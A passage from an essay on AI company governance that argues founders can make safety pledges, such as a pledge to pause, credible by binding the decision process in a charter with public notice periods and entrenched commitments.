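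Employees and donors make sacrifices because of promises that a company can withdraw. An engineer who accepts $60,000 a year less than a rival offers, because of a pledge to pause, has given up $180,000 after three years. If the board then drops the pledge, she can resign but can't get the money back. Early supporters are in a similar position, and so is a regulator who decides that a company with such a pledge needs less supervision.

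Founders can largely answer both objections by making their decision process binding and leaving the technical details to a policy. A charter could require the company to publish any weakening of its release rules 60 days before it takes effect, together with the mission director's written opinion. The company could still correct a bad test schedule after the notice period. Employees would have time to object, and donors could withhold the next payment.

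Some commitments are worth making harder to break, such as the company's broad purpose, its status as a public benefit corporation, and the rules for appointing the mission director. These depend on few technical judgements and should rarely need correcting. A startup can describe its other safety measures as plans and tell job applicants who may change them.
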